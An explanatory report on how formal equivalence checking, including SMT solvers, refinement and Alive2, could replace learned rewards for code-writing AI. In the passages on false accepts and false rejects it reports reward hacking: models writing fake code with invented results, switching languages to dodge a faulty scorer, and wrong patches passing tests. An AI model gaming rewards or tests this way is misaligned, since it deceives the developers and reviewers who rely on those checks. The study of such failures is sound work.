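# How far formal equivalence checking can replace learned rewards for code-writing AI

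## What rewards a code-writing model, and what an equivalence checker decides

Formal equivalence checking is a family of methods for proving that two programs, or two circuit designs, behave the same on every input. Chip designers use it to confirm that the rewrites between a first design and the finished layout have not changed what the circuit does. Software engineers use it to check that an edited or optimised program still behaves like the previous version.

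Developers of AI models that write code need to judge their output both during training, when a score on each attempt steers the model, and afterwards, when someone must decide whether to accept a change the model has made. Learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to score outputs, can provide these judgements. An equivalence checker could provide some of them instead, but how many depends first on what it can decide.

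### How a score changes the model

A code-writing model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so one request can produce many different programs. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities towards programs that score well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of a common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), into four steps. The model writes a group of programs for the same request. A scoring rule gives each program a reward r. The training code then compares each reward with the rest of the group, which yields the program's advantage:

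A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, a small update to the model's parameters makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which two score 1 and six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round. The scores are the only information in the round about whether the code is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the scoring rule accepts, including wrong programs.

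### Where the score comes from

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide mix of rewards found in more than 50 papers. Some of these rewards only measure how closely the new code's text resembles a reference answer. The main candidates for judging whether code behaves correctly are a learned reward model, executed tests and a formal checker's verdict.

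A learned reward model can score any program, including a fragment that does not run, and it can give partial credit. *Beyond Binary* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of this dense feedback, misalignment and extra computation. The underlying weakness is that the reward model only approximates correctness. It has learned what correct code tends to look like, and training strongly favours programs that it rates highly. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting drift towards outputs that score well without being correct. Learned judges vary considerably in accuracy, and Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

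Executed tests are a verifiable reward, meaning that an ordinary program computes the score, but they can miss bugs on inputs they don't cover. Even the "error-free" baseline in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) means only that the program passed its tests, since a finite suite cannot establish correctness on every input. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured this gap on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests per task. Zhang trained a small model on the original tests and audited all 2,821 cases in which they rewarded a program that failed a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. Nearly half of those programs, weighted by how often they occurred, contained real bugs. A wrong program that passes the weak tests does so every time it appears, so the error does not average out over training. Tests in real repositories also miss bugs. In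 one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

A formal verdict is also a verifiable reward, but it covers every input, because the tool analyzes the program instead of running it on samples. The tool may not reach a verdict, either because it runs out of time or because it does not support a feature of the language. Even when it does, a pass or fail can be too coarse to learn from. Ma and colleagues point out that when a base model must write both a program and its proof, nearly every attempt fails and gets the same score, which is the all-zero group described above.

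### What equivalence means, and why no algorithm always decides it

Write P for the reference program, usually the code before the change, and Q for the new one. Let D be the set of allowed inputs. The two programs are equivalent if

for every x in D, P(x) = Q(x).

Under this definition, whoever sets up the check has to choose D, since two programs may agree on positive numbers and differ on negative ones. They also have to choose what counts as output. *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, by Backes, Person and colleagues, requires the same return value and the same final global state, so it doesn't compare running time.

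*Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) uses partial equivalence, which requires two programs to give equal outputs on equal inputs whenever both terminate. This is a reasonable simplification when a careful engineer wrote both versions. It would be a poor training reward on its own, because a program that loops forever is partially equivalent to every other program.

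No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M eventually stops when it runs on x. Machiry's *Undecidability of Program Properties* gives a short argument connecting the two problems. For any M and x, we can write two small programs. One ignores its input and returns 1. The other runs M on x, discards the result, and returns 1. If M stops on x, both programs return 1 on every input, so they are equivalent. If M never stops on x, the second program never returns, so they are not equivalent. A perfect equivalence decider could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

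Equivalence is in one respect harder to confirm than halting. If a program halts, an observer can confirm it by running the program and waiting. University of Washington's *Turing machines and more decidability* (2014), a set of lecture slides, places equivalence among the problems for which neither a yes nor a no can always be confirmed this way. Running two programs can't show that they agree on infinitely many inputs, and it can't always expose a difference, because one program may return an answer while the other runs forever.

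The theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but many methods can still handle some of them. If the set of possible inputs is finite and both programs always stop, trying every input decides equivalence in principle. This quickly becomes impractical. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion comparisons a second would take nearly 600 years. Backes and colleagues make their problem decidable by limiting how deep the analysis follows loops and recursive calls. The result of this bounded check holds only up to that limit.

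### How a solver reaches a verdict

Most checkers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for the hard part, which takes a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays and looks for values that make it true. To compare two programs, the checker has the solver look for an input on which they differ.

Suppose the old code computes (x / 2) × 2 on an 8-bit unsigned integer, with division rounding down, and the new code computes x & 254, which keeps every binary digit of x except the lowest and sets that one to zero. The checker submits the formula

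(x / 2) × 2 ≠ (x & 254).

The solver can treat each of the eight binary digits of x as a true-or-false variable. Halving x and then doubling it keeps the upper seven digits and sets the lowest to 0. The new code does the same, so no digit of the output can differ. The solver therefore returns "unsat", meaning that no value of x satisfies the formula and the programs are equivalent on all 256 inputs. If the model had instead simplified the code to x, the formula would be (x / 2) × 2 ≠ x. The solver would return "sat" and could supply a value such as x = 1, for which the old code gives 0 and the new code gives 1. A test suite that tried only 0, 2 and 10 would have missed this error.

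*Basic Commands*, a guide to the solver Z3, lists a third possible reply, "unknown", for formulas that the solver cannot settle. A practical checker accordingly has three verdicts:

- Proved: no allowed input separates the programs.
- Refuted: the checker has a counterexample, a concrete input on which they behave differently.
- Inconclusive: the checker has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

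Anyone can confirm a refutation by running both programs on the counterexample. A proof of equivalence is harder to inspect, but some solvers can emit a certificate for an "unsat" reply that a separate program can validate, as cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains.

Running the counterexample matters because some tools report differences that do not exist. Backes and colleagues give an example in a few lines of C. If a number is divisible by 4, the old version adds 4 to it and the new version adds 2, and both then call a helper function that tests whether the result is even. The result is even in both versions, so they are equivalent. SymDiff, an earlier tool, saves effort by treating the helper as an unknown function and assuming only that equal arguments give equal results. The arguments here are unequal, so SymDiff reports the versions as not equivalent. No input reproduces this difference,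 and a tool that has checked no further should report the result as inconclusive.

### A reference program or a written specification

Equivalence checking compares one piece of code with another, whereas much of the research on formal rewards compares code with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Ma and colleagues give the example of a function that searches an array for a value and returns a position i. Their specification, written in the verification language Dafny, has three conditions: i is between 0 and the array's length; if i is less than the length, the value is at position i; and the value does not appear before position i.

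All three are necessary. Without the last one, a program that always returns the array's length, without reading any of its elements, would satisfy the other two. *SpecRL* (2026) is an attempt to train models not to write specifications with this flaw, which a verifier accepts even though they permit behaviour that the real code could never produce. Comparing the program that always returns the length with an older, working version of the search function would expose the error on an array containing only the value being searched for.

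The main attraction of a reference program is that proving two versions equivalent avoids the problem of specifying what the program should do, as Godlin and Strichman write in *Regression verification*. They also expect the proof to be easier in practice because it breaks naturally into parts. Strichman and Veitsman add that its difficulty depends on how much the versions differ in meaning, not on their size. Specifications for real software are long. The median is 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues use to train on issues from widely used Python projects, compared with 16 for the mostly textbook programs in DafnyBench.

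Equivalence checking makes the reference program's bugs part of the standard, so a rewrite that preserves an old error passes and one that repairs it fails. A specification can define behaviour that no existing program has, which new features and bug fixes need. Ma and colleagues always train against specifications, so their results apply to equivalence checking only by analogy.

### False accepts and false rejects

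A false accept is a favourable verdict on a wrong program. A false reject is an unfavourable verdict on a correct one, and a training setup that pays nothing for inconclusive verdicts turns each of those into a false reject whenever the code was in fact right. If a is the share of wrong programs that the scoring rule accepts and b the share of correct programs that it rejects, Rad and colleagues show that, for errors that strike at random, the direction of learning depends on

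J = 1 − a − b.

The model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. This is encouraging for an equivalence checker because, if its proofs are sound and its reference program is right, a is close to zero, and J stays positive as long as the checker proves some of the correct programs. Leaving half of the correct programs undecided would slow learning but not reverse it. Even at equal J, false accepts do more harm than false rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi's table, in runs by Rad and colleagues on Python tasks with J at 0.3, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when false rejects dominated, and 14.6 when false accepts dominated.

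Real errors are rarely random, and the asymmetry grows when a model can learn what triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in the scoring of arithmetic problems. Rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting mark only delayed training, because the model learned to avoid the mark. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" made training collapse: the model learned to write fake code with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6%, against 85.6% with clean scoring. False accepts did little harm in Zhang's experiment, where training on the leaky tests left the model only 0.20 percentage points behind on held-out tasks and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps. Those were small models on short exercises, and their mistakes looked like ordinary bugs rather than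 a learned trick.

False rejects can also harm training. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, the model switched to answering in Chinese. An equivalence checker's inconclusive verdicts would also follow a pattern, since they cluster on code that is hard to analyse, such as loops. Giving no reward for such code could train the model to avoid it, even when the task called for it. If the checker never proved any correct program of some kind, b would equal 1 for that kind and the model would learn nothing from those programs.

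Review works on single decisions, so an error cannot average out over thousands of samples. A false accept puts changed behaviour into the product with a proof attached, which makes people less likely to check it again. A false reject takes an engineer's time, but only a little if the checker supplies a counterexample to run. An inconclusive verdict sends the change back to the human or learned judge who would have read it anyway, so the share of such verdicts largely determines how much work the checker saves.

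## Deciding whether a change has a reference to be checked against

An equivalence checker needs an existing program to compare the new code with, and many coding tasks lack one. The first step is therefore to sort tasks by how much of the new code's correctness can be checked against the old code.

A refactoring restructures code without changing what it does, so the original code is a complete reference. The same is true of an optimisation or a port to another language, and in compilation the source code is the reference for the machine code. A bug fix has a partial reference, because the old program is right except on the inputs that trigger the fault. A new feature has no reference for the behaviour it adds, and a program written from a text request has none at all. *Conditional equivalence* (Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo, 2010) similarly describes equivalence checking as useful for refactoring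 but of limited help with most bug fixes and feature additions, which change behaviour on purpose.

Matching even a complete reference does not show that a change is useful. A proof that an optimised function returns the same results does not show that it runs faster. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,130 performance-related pull requests (changes proposed for a project's maintainers to review) from AI agents. Among those that offered any evidence of the improvement, only 50.9% gave a performance figure. Equivalence also does not show that a refactoring was the one the developers wanted. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues) gave agents large refactoring tasks from real projects. When the instructions named just a general area to improve, GPT-5.2's alignment with the human refactoring was only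 7.9%. A person or a learned judge therefore has to assess whether a rewrite that preserves behaviour is useful.

### How many agent changes preserve behaviour

Three studies give shares for most of the relevant kinds of change. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents, up to August 2025, from the public AIDev dataset. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, GPT-4.1-mini assigned each pull request to one of 11 categories based on its title and description. *Agentic Much?* (2026) covers 790 commits (saved sets of edits) by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The labels for 513 of them came from a prefix in the commit message, such as "fix:", and two of the researchers classified the rest. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe,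 Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 213 merged Claude Code pull requests by hand and allowed several labels for each.

| Study | Refactoring | Performance | Bug fix | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 6.8% | 1.0% | 24.1% | 43.0% |
| *Agentic Much?* | 9.9% | no such category | 29.9% | 35.7% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 24.9% | 5.2% | 31.0% | 26.8% |

The gap in refactoring, from 6.8% to 24.9%, probably comes more from the labelling than from the agents. When GPT-4.1-mini gave each pull request one label, only 8.9% of Claude Code's counted as refactoring. Human pull requests show a similar gap, with 5.6% under the single-label method and 14.9% in the hand-labelled sample. A pull request that adds a feature and tidies the surrounding code counts only as a feature under the single-label method, and 39.9% of the agent pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues read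 had more than one purpose.

Other ways of classifying changes give different results again. In *AgentPack* (2025), whose labels come from a small language model, new features are also the most common kind of change and performance improvements the rarest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses an algorithm to find recurring topics in 9,428 pull requests instead of using fixed categories, and documentation is the most common topic. More recently, Peng and colleagues found 1,356 performance pull requests among 78,696 by agents up to June 2026, or 1.7%. They used title prefixes where these existed and a language model elsewhere. When they checked the labels against a hand-labelled sample of 100, about one in six of the pull requests labelled as performance work was something else.

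Refactoring, performance and code style changes, the ones with a complete reference, make up about 8% of agent pull requests in the single-label count by Rahman and colleagues. Bug fixes, which have a partial reference, make up another 24%. New features account for 43%, and most of the remaining quarter is documentation, tests and build configuration, where there is often no program behaviour to compare.

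The 8% understates the opportunity, because much refactoring happens inside other changes. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) applies RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects refactorings by comparing the structure of two versions, to 14,998 Java commits by agents. Of the refactoring operations it found, 36.6% were in commits whose messages did not state any intention to refactor, even though keywords as general as "add" and "fix" counted as stating one. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports refactorings in 21.43% of agents' patches for reported issues, compared with 36.72% of human patches. Refactoring tasks can also contain other changes. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of real refactorings, a language model labelled 41.2% of the tasks as also containing a bug fix and 43.5% a new feature.

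A pull request's label is therefore a poor guide to what a checker can do with it. It makes more sense to look for a reference function by function. If a function exists both before and after the change, the old version is a candidate reference, and someone then has to state where the new version's behaviour may differ.

### Choosing what has to stay the same

Exact equivalence is the natural requirement for a refactoring. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), a paper on checking new versions of programs against old ones, defines a strict form of equivalence in which both versions must also terminate on the same inputs.

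Sometimes the old program leaves a choice open. Suppose a function returns the distinct words in a text and its documentation promises no particular order. A new version that always returns them alphabetically does nothing the old one ruled out, yet exact equivalence could reject it. Refinement handles this case. If P(x) is now the set of results that the old program allows on input x, and Q(x) the set that the new one allows, the requirement is

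for every x, Q(x) ⊆ P(x).

The direction of the change matters. Replacing the alphabetical version with the unordered one would fail, since callers may depend on the order. Checking compilers also requires refinement, because languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined.

A precondition restricts the comparison to inputs that the function should receive. Take a function that scans an array from start to end and reports whether it contains a given value. A faster version might use binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the array still to be searched, but that only works if the array is sorted. Without a precondition, the checker would produce a counterexample such as looking for 1 in [2, 3, 1], where the scan finds the value and binary search misses it. With the precondition the requirement becomes

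for every x, if pre(x) then P(x) = Q(x),

where pre(x) means that the array is sorted. The proof is only useful if every caller really does pass a sorted array, which is a separate thing to check.

Bug fixes call for equivalence outside a stated region R, the set of inputs on which the old program was wrong:

for every x, if x is not in R then P(x) = Q(x).

The logic is the same as for a precondition, except that the excluded inputs do occur and are the reason for the change, so they need a separate check.

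Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues showed that a single framework can cover several of these relations. Their "mutual summaries" are contracts that relate the behaviour of two programs, with equivalence and conditional equivalence as special cases. They built a prototype in SymDiff. Choosing the right relation for each change is the harder practical problem.

### A bug fix that is equal except when the list is empty

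Suppose a function P returns the average of a list of integers, rounded down, by dividing their sum by the length of the list. On an empty list it divides by zero and crashes. A user asks for it to return 0 instead, and a model writes a new version Q. The region R contains only the empty list, so the requirement is

for every list xs, if xs ≠ [] then P(xs) = Q(xs).

To look for a violation, the checker asks the solver for a list that satisfies

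xs ≠ [] and P(xs) ≠ Q(xs).

If the new version, Q, returns 0 for an empty list and otherwise runs the old code, the two versions agree on every non-empty list. If the model instead wrote the condition as "fewer than two elements", a test on the empty list would still pass, but the solver could return [5] as a counterexample, because the old version gives 5 and the new one gives 0.

The formula puts no constraint on the output for the empty list, so a version that returned 17 there would pass. The fix therefore also needs the condition Q([]) = 0, which a single test can confirm. Few regions are this small. If a fix changes how a program treats every date before 1970, a few tests cannot settle whether the new results are right, and the rest must be checked against a specification or judged by a person or a learned reward model. If a fix changes a rounding rule that affects almost every output,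 R covers nearly every input and the old program is hardly any help.

Someone has to choose R before the model writes its code, because a model that chose R itself could exempt any input on which its code misbehaved. The checker will miss real regressions if R is too large and refute a correct fix if R is too small, though in the second case the counterexample shows where to widen R.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* avoids listing the inputs by hand. It uses a property φ to mark the behaviour worth preserving, and requires the versions to agree wherever the old version's result satisfied φ. If φ means "does not crash", the empty list is automatically excluded because the old version crashes on it. This works for crashes and failed assertions. It does not help when a program returns the wrong number without an error, unless φ describes the right number, which requires someone to write part of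 a specification.

The old version can also serve as a reference for a new feature if the program's behavior on some inputs should stay the same. When a change adds an optional setting, the checker can require the old and new versions to agree whenever the setting is off. That protects existing users but leaves the feature itself unchecked.

### Supplying a reference where none exists

During training, the developers can choose tasks that someone has already solved. Collections of programming exercises often include a working solution, which can act as P while the model sees only the text of the exercise. Exact equivalence is too strict if an exercise has several right answers. If the task is to return any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, a model may find a different valid pair from the known solution. The developers then have to either check refinement against everything the exercise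 allows or change the exercise to require one particular pair. Known solutions don't help with reviewing a new request, since nobody has solved it yet.

A specification can take the place of the missing program, but a loose one accepts wrong code, as with the search function that always returned the array's length. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, require the code and the specification to match in both directions. Their check compares a program with a specification, not with another program. If S(x, y) means that the specification permits output y on input x, the two conditions are

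for every x, S(x, Q(x)), and

for every x and y, if S(x, y) then y = Q(x).

Showing that code and a specification are equivalent takes two proofs. The first is ordinary verification, which shows that the code does what the specification requires. The second shows that the specification permits no output other than the code's. For example, a function that returns the larger of two integers, a and b, meets a specification that requires only a result of at least a. For the second proof, the Dafny verifier takes an arbitrary value that the specification permits and tries to prove that it equals the function's output. With a = 1 and b = 2, the specification permits 3 but the function returns 2, so the proof fails. Requiring a result of at least b as well would still permit 3, so the specification also has to require the result to be one of the two inputs.

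Zeng and colleagues give the equivalence score to a pair that passes both directions. The specification is then as strict as a reference program, which is not always desirable. For example, they count a specification for picking the even numbers out of an array as ambiguous because it leaves the order of the results open, but that would be fine for a caller who doesn't care about the order.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the program does what the user wanted, since a model that writes both the program and the specification can make them agree on an easier task. So in the evaluation's second step, a language model translates the specification back into ordinary language, and Claude-4 judges whether it matches the request. The evaluation still relies on a learned judge, but that judge reads a short description instead of assessing the code.

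Of the benchmark's 2,389 problems, 2,174 come from the exercise site LeetCode. Claude composed the other 215 from combinations of topic tags, so that models could not have seen them in training. On new problems of this kind, with four attempts at each, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and specifications, at 2.65%, and many of those solutions simplified the task. Claude-4-sonnet solved 75.81% of an older benchmark, CloverBench, but none of the new problems. These are 2025 models, so the rates are probably out of date. Still, Zeng and colleagues themselves obtained specifications that provably matched the code for only 161 problems. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write stronger specifications, but almost none of its output was complete enough to earn the score.

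### When the reference has bugs of its own

If the reference has bugs, a reward based on matching it can favor code that reproduces them. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) accepts that checking against a reference gives a weaker notion of correctness, but defends it for large programs where full verification is impractical.

How much harm the fault does depends on the task. A refactoring is meant to preserve the old behaviour, so a model that sees the old code and keeps its bug has done what the user asked, and training on that outcome teaches it to leave behaviour alone. The user may well want the bug fixed, but as a separate change with its own stated region.

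The objection is stronger when the reference is a hidden solution to an exercise. One of the expert-written Dafny programs that Zeng and colleagues inspected was meant to return the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. Its loop stopped one element early, so a search for 3 in [1, 3] returned −1. If this program were the reference, the checker would refute every correct solution. The measure J = 1 − a − b from the previous section would then fall to −a, where a is the share of wrong programs accepted. If no attempt reproduces the bug, a is zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise. If some attempts make the same off-by-one error, only they get the reward and training pushes the model towards that error, so common mistakes in reference solutions do more harm than unusual ones.

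Specifications don't remove this risk. The faulty search function passed verification because its specification permitted −1 on every input. It came from a set of 50 expert-written examples. An earlier review had found fault with 10% of them, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Test suites can also contain errors. In one of Zeng and colleagues' generated exercises, two of the 40 tests broke the exercise's own rules, so an otherwise correct program failed them.

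A faulty reference program is easier to detect than a specification that permits too much. A loose specification accepts incorrect programs along with correct ones, so nothing draws attention to the fault. If the reference is wrong, every correct program differs from it, and the checker can supply an input on which their outputs differ. When the checker rejects all of a model's attempts at an exercise on the same input, someone should work out the right answer for that input by hand before using the exercise again.

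## Checking loop-free code with a solver

Functions without loops are the easiest to check against a reference. Each instruction runs at most once, so a single formula can describe everything the function might do. The tools that build these formulas come mostly from compiler research, where engineers had to check machine-made rewrites long before language models produced any.

### From proving the compiler to checking its output

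A compiler rewrites a program many times to produce machine code, and a mistake in any rewrite can break a correct program. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, give CompCert and CakeML as examples, but note that such proofs take a lot of work and each covers only one source language and toolchain.

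In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each of a compiler's outputs against its input instead of proving the compiler correct. George Necula followed with a validator in 2000. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (Rose and Bansal, 2024) lists it among those that compare a compiler's intermediate code before and after a change. According to *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the earliest tools could only handle changes that left a program's branches and loops in place.

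The check does not depend on how a rewrite was produced, so it works equally well on a language model's output. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) chose it in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* partly because a language model does not follow a fixed algorithm that someone could verify in advance.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

Alive2, built by Lopes and colleagues, checks rewrites inside LLVM, an open-source compiler framework for languages including C, C++, Rust and Swift. LLVM translates them all into one simple instruction language, its intermediate representation (IR), and does much of its optimising there. Alive2 takes two versions of a function in IR and tries to prove that the new one is an acceptable replacement for the old. It could also compare a developer's original with a model's rewrite, once a compiler has translated both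 into IR. Python and JavaScript do not normally pass through LLVM, so they need a different tool.

Alive2 first turns each function into formulas. It represents an integer as a bit-vector, with one true-or-false variable per bit, and defines each instruction by its effect on those bits. Ordinary 8-bit addition, for example, wraps around at 256. Where the code branches, Alive2 writes each result as a conditional expression that takes one value if the condition holds and another if it doesn't. Each function ends up with three expressions, for the returned value, the contents of memory, and whether the function did something undefined.

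It then has the solver Z3 search for an input on which the new function breaks the rules. An "unsat" reply proves the rewrite.

Alive2 splits the search into several smaller queries, which are easier to solve and lead to more specific error messages. The first query checks that at least one input satisfies the assumptions, because any rewrite would pass if none did. Later queries check for inputs on which only the new function has undefined behavior, then for different return values, and finally for differences in memory.

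Alive2 treats many of the instructions it cannot model as unknown functions that may return anything. If a counterexample depends on one of these functions, Alive2 lists the unsupported features instead of reporting an error, which avoids false alarms like SymDiff's.

### What refinement allows

Alive2 checks refinement because compilers often change the meaning of code in ways that the language permits, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. Most of this freedom comes from undefined behaviour, which takes two main forms in LLVM.

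LLVM promises nothing about a program that performs an operation with immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer. Poison is milder and marks a single result as meaningless. For instance, shifting a 32-bit integer by 32 or more places gives poison because ARM and x86 processors produce different answers. Poison spreads through later arithmetic, but it becomes immediate undefined behaviour only if the program uses it where it needs a definite value, such as in a branch condition. LLVM also had undef, a value that could differ each time the program read it, but *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLVM has deprecated it.

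They define refinement by three cases. For every allowed input:

- If the old function triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

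Without undefined behaviour, only the third case applies and refinement becomes equivalence. But any program refines a function that divides by zero on every input, so a reference with widespread undefined behaviour is useless as a standard.

Lopes and Regehr illustrate the direction of the rule with a function that divides its first argument by its second. A version that returns 8888 when the second argument is zero refines the original, whose behaviour is undefined in that case. The reverse change fails because it replaces a defined result with undefined behaviour.

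A bug in LLVM shows why poison needs its own case. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction that replaces one byte in a row of 16. If the position is larger than 15, the result is poison, which would allow the row to contain any 16 bytes. But LLVM produced machine code that wrote a byte at whatever position it received, so a large value overwrote unrelated memory. The corrected code reduces the position modulo 16, so it may change the wrong byte, but only one inside the row.

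### A midpoint that is correct under two assumptions

Suppose a function computes the midpoint of two 8-bit unsigned integers as (a + b) / 2, with division rounding down, and a model replaces this with a + (b − a) / 2. The two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra. But an 8-bit unsigned integer can only hold values from 0 to 255, so whether the two versions are equivalent depends on what happens when a result falls outside that range.

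If addition and subtraction wrap around, the solver looks for a and b such that

((a + b) mod 256) / 2 ≠ (a + ((b − a) mod 256) / 2) mod 256.

The solver can return a = 100 and b = 200. The old code adds them to get 300, which wraps to 44, and returns 22. The new code returns 100 + 100 / 2 = 150. The checker therefore rejects the rewrite, even though 150 is the true midpoint and 22 is the result of an overflow bug.

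The developer may never have intended the sum to overflow. In IR, the addition can carry a "no unsigned wrap" flag, which makes an overflowing sum poison. The pair (100, 200) is then no longer a counterexample, since any value may replace poison. The solver can still return a = 100 and b = 50, for which the old code gives 150 / 2 = 75. In the new code, 50 − 100 wraps to 206, half of that is 103, and the function returns 100 + 103 = 203.

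In all the remaining counterexamples, a is larger than b. If every caller passes the smaller number first, as a binary search does with the two ends of its range, a ≤ b can be a precondition. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* shows how to write a precondition as an "assume" instruction in the old function. An input that violates the assumption triggers immediate undefined behaviour in the old function, so it can't produce a counterexample.

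The solver now returns "unsat", and a short derivation confirms it. Let d = b − a. Because a ≤ b, the subtraction does not wrap. If a + b is at most 255, then

(a + b) / 2 = (2a + d) / 2 = a + d / 2.

The last step is valid even with rounding, because halving 2a leaves no remainder. The new code's addition cannot overflow either, since a + d / 2 ≤ a + d = b ≤ 255. If a + b exceeds 255, the old result is poison, and the new code only has to avoid immediate undefined behaviour, which addition, subtraction and division by 2 never trigger.

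The solver works without this insight, by ruling out every combination of the 16 bits of a and b that could break the rule. The two versions have to agree on only 16,512 of the 65,536 possible pairs, those where a ≤ b and the addition does not overflow. Both assumptions are necessary. For example, if addition wraps, the pair (100, 200) satisfies a ≤ b but refutes the rewrite.

### Alive2's record on LLVM

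Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite, which took around two and a half hours on an eight-core machine. It flagged 121 violations of refinement, but 15 of these came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by the time the paper appeared. LLVM's ordinary tests had rarely failed on this code because they compare the optimised code with the text a developer expected, which could itself be wrong.

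Some of the bugs came from gaps in the language's definition. LLVM's manual was unclear about what happens when an instruction that chooses between two values receives poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible answers, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. They had to help the developers agree on one answer before anyone could say which code was wrong, and the project led to eight changes to the manual. Anyone building a checker for a language without a precise definition has to do the same work first.

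LLVM's developers now use Alive2 routinely. More than 900 entries in the project's issue tracker link to the tool's online version, according to Berger and colleagues, and LLVM's guide tells contributors to include Alive2 proofs when they propose new simplifications.

Alive2's proofs can be wrong. When Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen bugs that other people had reported, it caught 29. Two of the seven misses involved loops, which Alive2 checks only up to a fixed number of iterations. The other five came from a simplifying assumption about which variables a called function can change. While developing Alive2, they also found six bugs in Z3 that could make the solver give wrong answers. Anyone using Alive2 in training should therefore expect a few false accepts.

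The test suite consists mostly of small functions. Lopes and colleagues also checked LLVM's optimisations while it compiled five complete programs, with a limit of one minute and one gigabyte of memory for each call to the solver. They counted the pairs of functions that an optimisation had changed:

| Program | Changed pairs (rounded) | Proved | Refuted | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
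|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 decided about 22% of all these pairs and about 48% of those that used only supported features. Some of the proved pairs contain loops, so those proofs hold only up to the iteration limit. More engineering could reduce the unsupported share, since common causes were function pointers and missing definitions for string and input/output functions. The timeouts are harder to remove, because raising the solver's limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. However, this means that training can use a short limit to save compute and still get most of the verdicts that a longer one would give.

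Berger and colleagues found a similar gap between test code and real programs. Their tool, arm-tv, uses Alive2 to check LLVM's translation from IR to 64-bit ARM machine code, and found 45 new bugs. With a ten-minute limit per function, 3.1% of checks on functions from LLVM's test suite timed out, compared with 40% on functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs. The benchmark functions tend to be larger, but they also timed out more often than test functions of similar size because they use pointers heavily.

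These figures may overstate how well the method would judge AI-written code. Many compiler optimisations change a function only slightly, but a model may restructure all of it in one step, which leaves less shared structure for the solver to use when comparing the two versions.

### Why the method works so well on circuits

Hardware equivalence checking shows how much that common ground matters. Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) write in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* that industry has used it widely for more than 20 years, with tools from Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys.

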